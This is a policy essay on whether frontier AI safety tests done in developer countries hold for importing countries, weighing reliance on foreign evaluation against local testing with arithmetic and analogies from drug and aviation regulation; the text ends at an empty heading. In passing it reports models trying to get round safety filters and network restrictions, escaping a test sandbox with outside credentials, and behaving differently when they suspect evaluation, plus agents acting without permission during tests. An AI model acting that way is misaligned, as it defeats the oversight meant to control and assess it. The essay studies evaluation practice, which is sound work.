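# Whether safety tests of frontier AI hold in the countries that import it

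## What safety evidence is and what it means for it to transfer

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies in a few developer countries, chiefly the United States and China, build them, and people use them nearly everywhere. An importing country is one that deploys a frontier model from abroad, through the provider's online service or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Safety evidence means the test results, trials, audits and incident records used to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most of it comes from the developer countries. A finding transfers if it remains true in a setting other than the one that produced it.

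Suppose a health ministry in an importing country wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. A vendor offers one that runs on Claude Opus 5, which the American company Anthropic released in July 2026. As proof of safety, the vendor attaches the model's system card, a developer's report of its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's actual system card for the model runs to nearly 200 pages and is fairly candid about the model's weak points. Very little of it concerns patients talking to a ministry's chatbot, so the ministry has to work out which results are relevant to its decision.

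### What a system card contains

Much of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 consists of capability tests, which measure what the model can do. Some check for dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, or replacing the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons, but concludes that it cannot replace the experts. Other capability tests measure useful skill. One of them, HealthBench Professional, uses 525 conversations, written by physicians, about clinical consultations, documentation and research. Opus 5 scored 73.4%, or 59.8% after a correction that penalises long answers. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, marked the answers as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers). The test seems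 relevant to the ministry, but the people asking its questions are doctors, and the ministry's users will mostly be patients.

Safeguard tests check whether the model's training, and any filters and monitoring around it, stop it from giving harmful help. Anthropic sent Opus 5 harmful requests on 16 kinds of forbidden or sensitive subject in English, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, French and Korean. The share of answers that did not assist the harm was 96.34% through the API, which outside companies use to build their products, and 98.54% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Anthropic places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation on claude.ai, but the API runs had none.

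The gap widens in long conversations. In these tests, another Claude model plays a user who follows a script of aims and tactics, and graders check whether Opus 5 behaves appropriately throughout. It behaved appropriately in 69% of suicide and self-harm conversations on the bare API and 90% on claude.ai. For child safety, the figures were 86% and 99%. The vendor's chatbot runs on the API, so the ministry should expect results closer to the lower figures unless the vendor has written instructions comparable to claude.ai's, as Anthropic urges outside developers to do.

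In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model's safeguards as a real adversary would. One outside firm spent roughly 100 hours attacking Opus 5 and completed a single task, using prompting that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. Another firm failed after about 16 hours, and a third failed with an automated attacker that made 150 attempts per task. All the tasks were cyberattacks, so the results are reassuring about cyberattacks, but they don't show how the model responds to a frightened parent who insists on a dose for a child.

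Alignment tests examine whether the model behaves harmfully without being asked to, for example by misleading users or getting around restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic combines automated audits with monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The monitoring caught attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Perhaps most useful for a health ministry, this part of the card also reports that Opus 5 sounded confident while unsure of its answer more often than Anthropic had expected, and that it made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 did, despite being more accurate overall.

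Other developers' documents have a similar structure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, then on safeguards and threat modelling (listing the harms, attackers and settings that the tests should cover). OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), adds health and mental-health benchmarks alongside tests of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard) and of whether the model obeys restrictions.

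Each number in such a document is a claim about one version of a model, facing one kind of user, in one setting. For Opus 5 these vary a good deal from test to test:

| Result | Version | Who played the user | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Final model, without production monitoring | Test prompts in seven languages | Bare API and claude.ai |
| Long conversations about self-harm | Final model, without production monitoring | A Claude model following an expert's script | Bare API and claude.ai |
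| HealthBench Professional | Final model at maximum effort | Physicians' written conversations | No tools, no custom instructions |
| Attacks on cyber safeguards | An earlier snapshot of the model | Contractors and automated attackers | Fixed hacking tasks |
| Covert influence campaigns | The final model, and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards | A simulated operator | Simulated social media |

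Near the front of the card, Anthropic states that its results come from the final model with safeguards included unless a section specifies otherwise, and several do. A ministry official who read only the summary could easily attribute a result to the wrong version of the model.

### Right about the test, and right elsewhere

Relying on results like these can go wrong in two ways. A result may be wrong for the conditions that were tested, which is a failure of internal validity, or it may be right for those conditions but wrong for others, which is a failure of external validity.

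*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes its terms for validity from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's work on experiments and adapts them to trials that give some participants access to an AI system and withhold it from others. Such a trial has internal validity if the AI, rather than some other difference between the groups, caused the difference in results. External validity concerns which people, tasks and settings the finding extends to. Construct validity concerns whether a score measures the thing of interest or only a proxy that is easy to mark. For example, a chatbot could do well on cases written by physicians and still be poor at noticing that a patient has left out the important symptom.

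The self-harm figures for Opus 5 show how a simple comparison can hide an internal problem. Anthropic credits the claude.ai system prompt with the improvement from 69% on the API to 90% on claude.ai. But the API figure averages runs with and without the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it answers, while the claude.ai figure comes only from runs with thinking switched on. The thinking mode may therefore account for some of the 21-point difference. A vendor who copied the system prompt but switched thinking off to save money might not get the whole benefit.

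Models that notice they are being tested are a harder problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and gave them tasks that mostly required escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The drop may be mostly real improvement, but it may also be partly because the newer model is better at guessing when it is being watched, and the percentages alone don't show how much each contributed. This doubt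 is as serious for an importing country that accepts the result as it is for Anthropic.

*Principles and Guidelines* lists the usual dangers to external validity: samples of Western, educated, rich participants, short artificial tasks, and AI systems that change faster than anyone can study them. It advises treating a single study as "informative about a specific configuration".

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that writing on the subject consists mainly of "threats", accounts of what might go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere, and rarely of "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which it may be applied there. They think this is partly because a researcher who cites threats looks prudent, while one who states an assumption invites attack on it. Licensing assumptions are more useful to a ministry deciding whether to rely on a foreign test result,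 because they specify what would have to be the same in both countries for the result to hold.

### What changes at the border

Four things can differ between the developer's tests and the ministry's chatbot.

The most obvious difference is in the users. For example, Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, but teenagers will contact a public health line. Patients also differ from the people who write the tests in what they know, what they leave out and how readily they take a fluent answer as a diagnosis.

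Language and culture change as well. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy primer from the research group Cohere For AI, described the safety work of the time as overwhelmingly English or monolingual. It also explained that translating English tests is a poor remedy, because prompts can lose their harmful intent or stop making sense, and passing such a prompt is no evidence that a model is safe. Cohere For AI instead had native speakers of eight languages write harmful prompts and label each harm as "global", recognisable anywhere, or "local", tied to a particular culture or history. The primer is nearly two years old, and developers now test in more languages (researchers have also measured the remaining gaps directly). But coverage is still uneven within a single card. Anthropic tested Opus 5's general knowledge on a benchmark that spans 42 languages, including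 Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but tested its handling of harmful requests in only seven. A vendor could truthfully tell the ministry that Anthropic had tested the model in Yoruba, and the ministry could easily take that to include harmful requests.

Whether safety evidence transfers also depends on the institution, meaning the people and routines around the model. The claude.ai system prompt directs users with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation. A vendor in another country who copied those instructions would send patients to a foreign phone number. More generally, the harm from a bad answer depends on what happens next. A nurse who reads the chatbot's advice before the patient does may correct an error in a minute, but in a district with no nurse the same error may go straight to the patient.

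Finally, the deployed system and its operating conditions can differ from what the developer tested, even when the model has the same name. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model with different safeguards, one open to all users and the other to organisations that apply for access. According to Help Net Security, when Fable's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus, answers instead. OpenAI's protections also vary with the setting. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model reaches the public. A test result from one of those stages is evidence about the protections used at that stage.

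Operating conditions include the date. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic put the overall risk from misalignment at "very low". By the time of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded Opus 5 after two months, and Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that the new model handled conversations about biological weapons better and those about tracking and surveillance worse. If the vendor upgrades the chatbot after the ministry signs, the attached card describes a model that patients no longer use.

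### Carrying a number across

Sometimes a result from abroad needs only arithmetic. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age alike in both cities, its effect in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenter imposes treatment x rather than observing who takes it, z is an age group, and the star marks the target city. The formula multiplies the original study's rate for each age group by that group's share of the target population, then adds up the results. Demographers have used this calculation, called standardisation, for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when it is valid.

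For the ministry, y is an unsafe answer, x is letting patients use the chatbot, and z can be the language of the conversation. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the model gives unsafe answers in 1% of English conversations and 6% of conversations in language B.

| | Unsafe answers | Share of the developer's test | Share of use in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 95% | 20% |
| Language B | 6% | 5% | 80% |
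| **Overall unsafe rate** | | **1.25%** | **5%** |

The developer's overall rate of unsafe answers is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%. The country's is 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 6% = 5%. In 100,000 conversations, the country would get 5,000 unsafe answers, where the ministry might have planned for 1,250. The model behaves identically in both places, and the developer's test was accurate for its own mix of languages.

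The ministry can do this calculation only if it has the failure rate for each language. It could infer very little from the overall rate of 1.25% alone. The overall rate would be the same if the model never failed in English and failed 25% of the time in language B, which would put the country's rate at 20%, or if all the failures were in English, which would put it near 0.26%. Anthropic reports the single-request results for Opus 5 as one figure for all seven languages.

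Reweighting also increases sampling error here, because it puts most of the weight on the part of the test with the fewest cases. If the developer's test had 2,000 prompts, then only 100 were in language B, and six of those drew unsafe answers. Six in 100 is compatible with a true rate in that language of about 2% to 13%, so the country's overall rate could be roughly 2% to 10%.

The shares should describe the people who will use the chatbot. A census doesn't identify them, and the records of an existing English-language hotline will miss speakers of language B if they never called it. Pearl and Bareinboim address the general problem, in which the treatment itself alters z. The weights must then come from the target population as it looks under the treatment.

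### Where reweighting fails

The formula assumes that the rate within each group is the same in both places, which can be false. For example, paid translators may have written the developer's language B prompts in tidy sentences, while the country's patients write in dialect, switch languages halfway through and use local brand names for medicines. If the true rate among these patients is 10% rather than 6%, the overall rate is 8.2%, not the ministry's estimate of 5%.

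Pearl and Bareinboim show how this happens with a variation on their two cities. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill but not age, and that age determines how people respond. A New Yorker with a given level of skill may belong to a different age group from someone in Los Angeles with the same level, so the rates within each skill group won't carry over. If the cities have the same ages and differ only in how early people acquire the skill, no correction is needed, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so researchers must know why the populations differ to tell which case applies.

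For a chatbot, language may likewise be a proxy for whatever produces unsafe answers, such as vague descriptions of symptoms or unfamiliar drug names. The ministry can check whether the foreign result carries over by testing a small, fresh sample from its own patients. This is called a bridging test, an idea from drug regulation. In 300 conversations in language B, a 6% rate would give about 18 unsafe answers and a 10% rate about 30, a difference that chance would seldom produce.

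Reweighting also fails when the original test contained no cases from a group, because there is no rate to multiply. Suppose 20% of the country's use is in English, 50% in language B and 30% in language C, which the developer never tested. English and language B together contribute 3.2 percentage points to the overall rate. Language C could contribute anywhere from 0 to 30 points, so the overall rate is between 3.2% and 33.2%, and reanalysing the foreign data cannot narrow that range. The harmful-request tests for Opus 5 included no cases in Bengali or Swahili, so reweighting their results cannot account for speakers of those languages.

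A harm that the test misses is harder to spot than a language it leaves out. Suppose people in one region treat infants' fevers with a toxic home remedy that the developer's graders had never heard of. The graders would have marked any answer that recommended it as safe. The measured unsafe rate would then be too low in every group where the remedy came up, and the formula's estimate for the new country would include the same error.

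### Four positions

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a diagram of the causes at work and marking each point where the two populations might differ. Leaving a point unmarked assumes that the populations are the same there, and somebody must be ready to defend that assumption. If every point is marked, nothing from the study population carries over. Much of the dispute about imported AI is over where the marks belong, and it has produced four positions.

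- **Rely on foreign tests.** An importing government should use the developer country's assessments in its own decisions, while staying responsible for them, and test again only where it has a specific reason to expect a difference.
- **Test the model locally.** The government should run its own evaluations, in its own languages and for its own harms, because foreign tests are thinnest exactly there.
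- **Judge the deploying institution.** The government should examine the clinic or agency that will use the system, since staffing, supervision and routes to human help decide whether a wrong answer hurts anyone.
- **Test jointly.** Governments should pool their testers and recognise each other's results, because few importing countries have the staff or the access to do the work alone.

Which of these policies is better depends heavily on four factual questions. The first is whether safeguards that work in the tested languages and cultures also work in others. If they mostly do, the case for repeating tests locally is much weaker. The second is whether the results of dangerous-capability tests hold across countries. The help an attacker gets from a model depends partly on what that attacker could already do, so results may differ between countries even though the tests appear to measure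 only the model. The third is whether results hold for other users and institutions, and the case for judging the deployer largely depends on the answer. The fourth, which has to be answered under all four positions, is whether an importing government can check what it is given, starting with whether the model behind the vendor's chatbot is the one described in the card.

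## The case for relying on evaluations done abroad

The case for relying on foreign tests starts from hazards that seem to lie in the model itself. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system can do so for a user in Lima as well as for one in London, because both cities run the same software. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training fixes a model's capabilities and every product built on the model inherits them. One of their examples is sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety training determine whether a model can produce it, and if it can, people may use it to do so in any country the model reaches. How well such test results hold across borders is an empirical question, but if they do hold, a second country learns little by repeating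 the tests.

These tests are also hard to staff. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes how the UK's AI Security Institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Institutes like it can also draw on national security information that the companies lack. The UK institute also gets early access to models. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to test it. In 2025 the institute tested GPT-5 before its release and found more than a dozen weaknesses that people could have exploited to make biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before the launch, so every importing country got the repaired model. A health ministry that began its own tests on launch day would have been too late to get those weaknesses fixed before release.

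Testing can itself be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. If testers that experienced can't fully contain a model, testing at dozens of new, less experienced sites would probably add to the danger.

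Repeating the same evaluations in every country would also be wasteful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will not want to arrange access in many different ways, or wait through many rounds of evaluation that yield the same evidence. If twenty countries each commissioned a 100-hour attack like the one on Opus 5's cyber safeguards, they would pay for 2,000 hours of work and get mostly the same findings. Those hours would be more likely to reveal something new if they were spent testing patients' questions in an untested language.

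### The cost of waiting

In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht explains how going without frontier AI could harm "middle powers", his term for a group that includes many of the larger economies outside the United States and China. Firms with weaker AI may lose business to rivals with stronger systems. Government offices may be unable to keep up with AI-written filings, legal challenges and synthetic media. Attackers will have nearly the best models through theft, jailbreaks or open weights, so a country that defends itself with worse ones will be at a disadvantage. Leicht admits that all this is uncertain, but he thinks these harms are likely enough that a responsible government should not forgo access.

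He is writing about access and doesn't discuss safety tests. But a government that holds a model back for testing loses some of the same benefits until the tests end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ministry's chatbot would do 1,000 units of good a month and that a full local evaluation takes three months. The delay loses 3,000 units of good. If the evaluation has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault that the foreign tests missed, waiting is worthwhile only if catching that fault prevents more than 60,000 units of harm (3,000 ÷ 0.05), which equals five years of the chatbot's benefits. At a 30% chance, the threshold falls to 10,000.

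This calculation supports relying on foreign evaluations for hazards that a competent institute has already examined, because a local repeat will seldom find much, but it supports local testing for advice in a language that nobody has tested. The ministry could also run a pilot in three clinics, with a nurse reading every answer, which would give it test results and some of the benefit at once. The calculation leaves out this option because it compares only waiting and launching everywhere.

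The economic costs Leicht describes come from a whole country falling behind, so a three-month check on one chatbot would cause very little of them. His security argument is more urgent, because a hospital network that waits three months for a defensive tool is exposed throughout that time if attackers already have something as good.

### Who holds this view

Few people argue outright that importing governments should rely on foreign tests of AI, but Granados Hernández comes close. She warns that competing national standards could leave companies with overlapping and confusing evaluations, and thinks London is, for now, the best place for the independent appraisal that governments will need. But she doesn't tell other governments to give up testing, and she concedes that the UK institute cannot impose its decisions on anyone and does not cover every threat. Herbie Bradley, who helped set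 up the institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Companies have an obvious interest in answering to one authority instead of many, and Granados Hernández reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led forum to set standards and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body.

Importing countries rely on foreign evaluations much more often by default than by deliberate decision. According to Leicht, they get most of their AI through open models, API access to foreign developers and ordinary consumer subscriptions. None of these routes in itself involves a government test. Schwab and colleagues looked for laws that might require such tests in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public evaluation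 body lacked the power to act on its findings. They counted legal provisions, not deployments, so some of these governments may well test models voluntarily. Where nobody does, users depend on whatever the developer or a foreign institute happened to check, even if nobody in the importing country has read the foreign assessment or decided that it applies there.

### What drug regulators do

Medicines regulators deliberately rely on each other's work. In 1969, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a certification scheme for medicines in international trade. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends using other authorities' work wherever possible, so that national staff can concentrate on work only they can do, such as watching for side effects and checking products on the local market. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum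 (IMDRF, 2026) applies the same approach to devices, partly because rapid development is straining regulators' resources.

The World Health Organization distinguishes reliance from recognition. A regulator that relies on a foreign assessment still makes its own decision and is responsible for it, while one that recognizes a foreign decision accepts it without further assessment. Mexico unilaterally recognizes approvals from certain foreign regulators.

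WHO describes four levels of reliance, each requiring more local work than the last. At every level, the authority must verify that the product is the same one the foreign authority assessed, including its composition, strength, manufacturing process and intended use. The first level requires only this check. At the second, the authority also confirms that the foreign conclusions apply at home, where patients may have other illnesses, take other medicines or live in a climate that spoils the drug sooner. The third is a shortened review of the original data, and the fourth is a full assessment shared with other authorities.

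Relying on evaluations done elsewhere can be quick. In one WHO procedure, authorities receive unredacted assessment reports, with the manufacturer's consent, and aim to decide within 90 days. The average was 71 days for 38 diagnostic products, according to WHO slides from late 2025. But Opus 5 was Anthropic's newest Opus model for only two months, so an AI regulator that copied the procedure might approve a model just after its successor came out.

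Drug regulators also have a method for deciding when foreign results need a local check. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998) guides European, Japanese and American regulators, and the European Medicines Agency still lists it as current. The guideline separates differences in patients' bodies (intrinsic factors), such as genes, age, weight and the condition of the liver and kidneys, from differences in their surroundings and culture (extrinsic factors), such as climate, diet, medical practice, how reliably patients take their medicine and how researchers run trials.

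A regulator who follows ICH first asks whether the foreign data meet local standards, then whether they apply to the local population. If it is unclear whether they apply, the company runs a bridging study, a limited trial in the new region.

Whether a bridging study is needed depends on how sensitive the drug is to these factors. A drug with a wide range of workable doses and few interactions may need no study if medical practice is similar in the two regions. A study is more likely to be needed if a small change in dose has a large effect, if the body breaks the drug down with an enzyme that varies between populations, or if people tend to misuse it, as they do painkillers and tranquillisers. For a sensitive drug of a familiar type, a short study of its effect on the body may be enough. If doctors in the new region combine the drug with different treatments, ICH calls for a controlled clinical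 trial. If a bridging study fails to confirm safety and efficacy, the company has to produce more clinical data.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Most of this has a counterpart in AI, though an imperfect one.

| Drug regulation | Imported model | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic factors, such as age and genes | Users' own traits, such as age, literacy and medical knowledge | Users write the input, so their traits change what the product does as well as how it affects them |
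| Extrinsic factors, such as medical practice and language | Staffing, law, local helplines, language | Language hardly alters a pill's effect but can alter every answer from a chatbot |
| Sensitivity to these factors | How far results vary with language, wording and setting | A drug's chemistry offers clues in advance, while testers mostly have to measure a model's sensitivity |
| Same product | Same model version, filters, instructions and settings | The provider can change any of them after approval |
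| Approved use | The task in the contract | Users can ask for anything |
| Foreign regulator's report | A public institute's evaluation or a developer's system card | The developer writes the card, and the institute may have no power to stop a release |

Under ICH's criteria, a model's ability to find software flaws would probably count as insensitive to local factors. The ministry's chatbot would be highly sensitive, because a small change in wording can alter its answer and patients will use it in ways nobody intended.

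The largest difference between medicines and AI models is how easily they can be changed after testing. A manufacturer who wants to change an approved medicine applies to the regulator, and Singapore offers a faster route if one of five foreign agencies has already approved the identical change. An AI provider can often alter a filter overnight without applying to anyone, so a local bridging test can go out of date as quickly as the foreign test.

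Open-ended use causes a different problem. A drug trial can concentrate on one disease and a few outcomes, and the ministry can likewise test questions about symptoms and medicines. But patients will also ask about other things, such as debt and grief, and a good result on medicines is weak evidence of how the model will answer those questions.

A small test can also miss rare faults. ICH estimates that detecting serious side effects that occur in around 1% of patients generally takes about 300 patients. The same arithmetic applies to conversations. A fault that affects one in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). To have the same chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 10,000, the ministry would need about 30,000 conversations, yet that fault would still reach about ten patients in 100,000 conversations with the public. A bridging test is good at finding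 common failures, but the ministry has to depend on larger foreign tests or on monitoring after launch to find rare ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is closer to AI in that aircraft contain a lot of software and manufacturers keep revising old designs. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies that it meets the safety rules. Authorities elsewhere then validate the certificate. They examine the points where their own rules differ or the design is unusual, accept the first authority's findings on much of the rest, and issue their own certificates.

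In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that dated from 1967. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that MCAS relied on a single sensor. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities then examined the approval as the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the checks to Boeing's own staff and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS from a fairly benign function to a much more aggressive one, but parts of the certification file were not updated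 to match. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the system. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would correct the controls immediately, but the crews on the two flights did not respond as assumed.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a serious objection to relying on foreign evaluations because its flight-control software, MCAS, was the same in Jakarta as in Seattle. A relying country is supposed to be able to leave hazards in the product itself to the home authority. But the American assessment was wrong even about American planes, a failure of internal validity, and every authority that accepted it made the same mistake. Repeating an assessment independently therefore has some value. If each assessor has a 20% chance of missing a given defect, three working independently have a 0.8% chance of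 all missing it (0.2³), though the gain is much smaller if they share methods and documents.

The chain of trust was also longer than it looked, because foreign authorities relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing. WHO recommends relying on an original assessment where possible, not on a decision that rests on someone else's assessment. The ministry's chain could be just as long. It trusts a vendor who attaches Anthropic's card, and parts of that card rest on contractors' tests or on grading by another Claude model.

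Foreign regulators became less willing to wait for the FAA. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The EU's aviation agency did its own review before letting the plane fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and said it would review American designs more independently in future.

Foreign regulators continued to validate American certificates, and the review's members did not ask them to stop. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, credited FAA certification with a major role in the safety of airliners, which had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. The members called delegation common practice and thought its extent does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is engaged and oversees it adequately. They recommended more experienced engineers at the FAA office that oversaw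 Boeing, a check of every design change against the whole aircraft, and fuller sharing of safety information with other countries after accidents.

This is a good defence of reliance in aviation, where investigators have studied crashes for decades and would notice if the system were failing badly. AI companies and regulators don't yet have a comparable record, so they have a weaker claim to trust.

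### When reliance would be justified

A ministry that wanted to rely on foreign tests responsibly could accept their findings on biological weapons and hacking, where its own staff could add little, and run bridging tests of how models answer patients' questions in the country's main languages.

The importing country would need enough of the assessor's report to know which model version, filters and settings the assessor tested for each finding the country accepts. The provider would have to confirm that the chatbot uses the same ones and promise to give notice of any change. Leicht considers the conditions in developers' standard API and consumer offerings mostly unenforceable, and wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers instead. The provider's promises would fit well in such an agreement.

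The assessor also needs to be independent of the developer and competent to test for the hazard in question. WHO advises authorities to publish a list of the foreign bodies they rely on and the criteria for choosing them. A similar list for AI would be short. It could plausibly include the UK institute for tests of cyberattack risks, but a developer would not qualify by publishing its own system card, even a candid one.

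Countries that rely on foreign evaluations still need some expertise of their own. WHO expects relying authorities to keep monitoring local harms themselves. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the FAA left the plane in service with revised instructions for pilots, and a second one crashed four months later. An authority that relied on the FAA to interpret accidents as well as to certify the plane would have had little basis for acting sooner.

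The case for relying on foreign evaluations would be seriously weakened if competent local evaluators, testing the same version of a model, regularly found dangerous abilities that the foreign assessors had missed. Frequent failures in bridging tests would also count against it. In 1998, ICH hoped that drug regulators would need less bridging data as they gained experience. A growing need for such data in AI would suggest that foreign results seldom apply locally.

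Governments would have to collect this evidence deliberately. APACMed (2026), an industry body for medical technology, complains that reliance programmes sometimes measure their success by "vanity metrics" such as the number of agreements, and would prefer measures such as the time saved for patients. For AI, a government would also have to count the faults it missed by relying on evaluations done abroad, because relying on them saves time even when the approved model is dangerous.

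## The case for testing models in the importing country

A government that relies on foreign evaluations also relies on the evaluators' list of what to look for. In the earlier example, graders who had never heard of the toxic fever remedy would have missed it however long they tested. Supporters of local testing think that such omissions are common, that they mostly affect countries far from the developers, and that it takes people who know those countries to notice them.

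*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues for testing models in the importing country. It responds to studies in which automated red-teaming beats human testers on standard benchmarks, which some readers take to mean that human testers are becoming dispensable. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, accepts the results but thinks they only measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population the list's writers had in mind and the population that uses the system.

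The case for local testing rests on three claims. Threat models reflect the people who write them, so today's are mostly based on the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. Tests built from a specification rarely reveal harms that the specification left out. Automation can't supply the missing categories, because searching an English-centred list more thoroughly doesn't reveal that the list is English-centred.

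The commercial tool Aymara AI, for example, turns written policies into hostile prompts. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) used it to write 25 prompts for each of ten policies, drawn from AI safety research, model providers' usage rules and regulations such as the EU's AI Act. The misinformation policy forbids claims that contradict scientific consensus, which would cover the fever remedy. But the five sample prompts in the paper are about vaccines and autism, 5G and COVID-19, climate change, the moon landing and a flat Earth. Contreras doesn't claim that the policies are exhaustive, and users can write their own. An importing country could add a policy on fever remedies and generate as many prompts as it wanted, but someone would first have to know about the remedy.

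Here the list included the category and lacked only the example. That makes Gaikwad's third step less certain, because a capable model might well produce some dangerous remedies if a tester asked it for false health beliefs held in a named region.

### Cash machines, drug trials and oximeters

Gaikwad draws on earlier failures in two other fields. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud, Ross Anderson found that security designers had prepared for criminals with the skills of a government signals agency. Most thefts, however, exploited mistakes in how banks installed and ran their systems, and many involved staff. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect staff to steal them about twice every working day. The stolen cards were mostly used at machines near the victim's home. English banks reasoned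 that a real security fault would cause withdrawals at random places around the country, so they blamed customers for being careless.

Anderson was not a neutral observer, because he was advising customers who were suing the banks, but he reports that the military had suffered the same kind of failures. He learned about the frauds partly by interviewing former bank employees and criminals and reading victims' statements. Gaikwad adds that later kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a calculation takes, also came from outside the original community. But the papers Gaikwad cites for these attacks appeared at cryptography's own conferences, so the people who wrote them can't have been very far outside that community.

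The first medical precedent is the exclusion of women from drug trials. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials of most drugs. The FDA (1993) later reversed this policy. Gaikwad writes that the data from those years on dosing, effectiveness and side effects came from a mostly male population. That may overstate the rule's direct effect, because it covered only Phase 1 and early Phase 2 trials, although women's health advocates argued that it discouraged access to later ones too. Oncology News International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women* describes a check made after the reversal of some 4,000 trials, about a quarter of which still excluded women of childbearing age solely because they might become pregnant.

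Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, are a more recent case. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared the devices' readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. Among readings of 92% to 96% at a Michigan hospital, the true level was below 88%, which is dangerously low, in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

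Researchers had documented the effect in 2005, according to Gaikwad, but that did not lead to a fix. In January 2025 the FDA proposed new testing advice, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Medical Brief reports that it would raise the number of people in a device's test from 10 to 150 and the share with dark skin from 15% to 25%, or from one or two people to about 38. The advice was still a non-binding draft in April 2026.

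The American women, Black patients in American hospitals and British bank customers in these cases all lived in the same country as the regulators, doctors and bankers who overlooked them. These precedents are good evidence that somebody should test a product on the people who will use it, but the tester could be the developer. The case for testing by importing governments also depends on developers being slow to notice problems abroad, which seems likely given how long experts took to deal with the problems at home.

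### A probe that fits on a laptop

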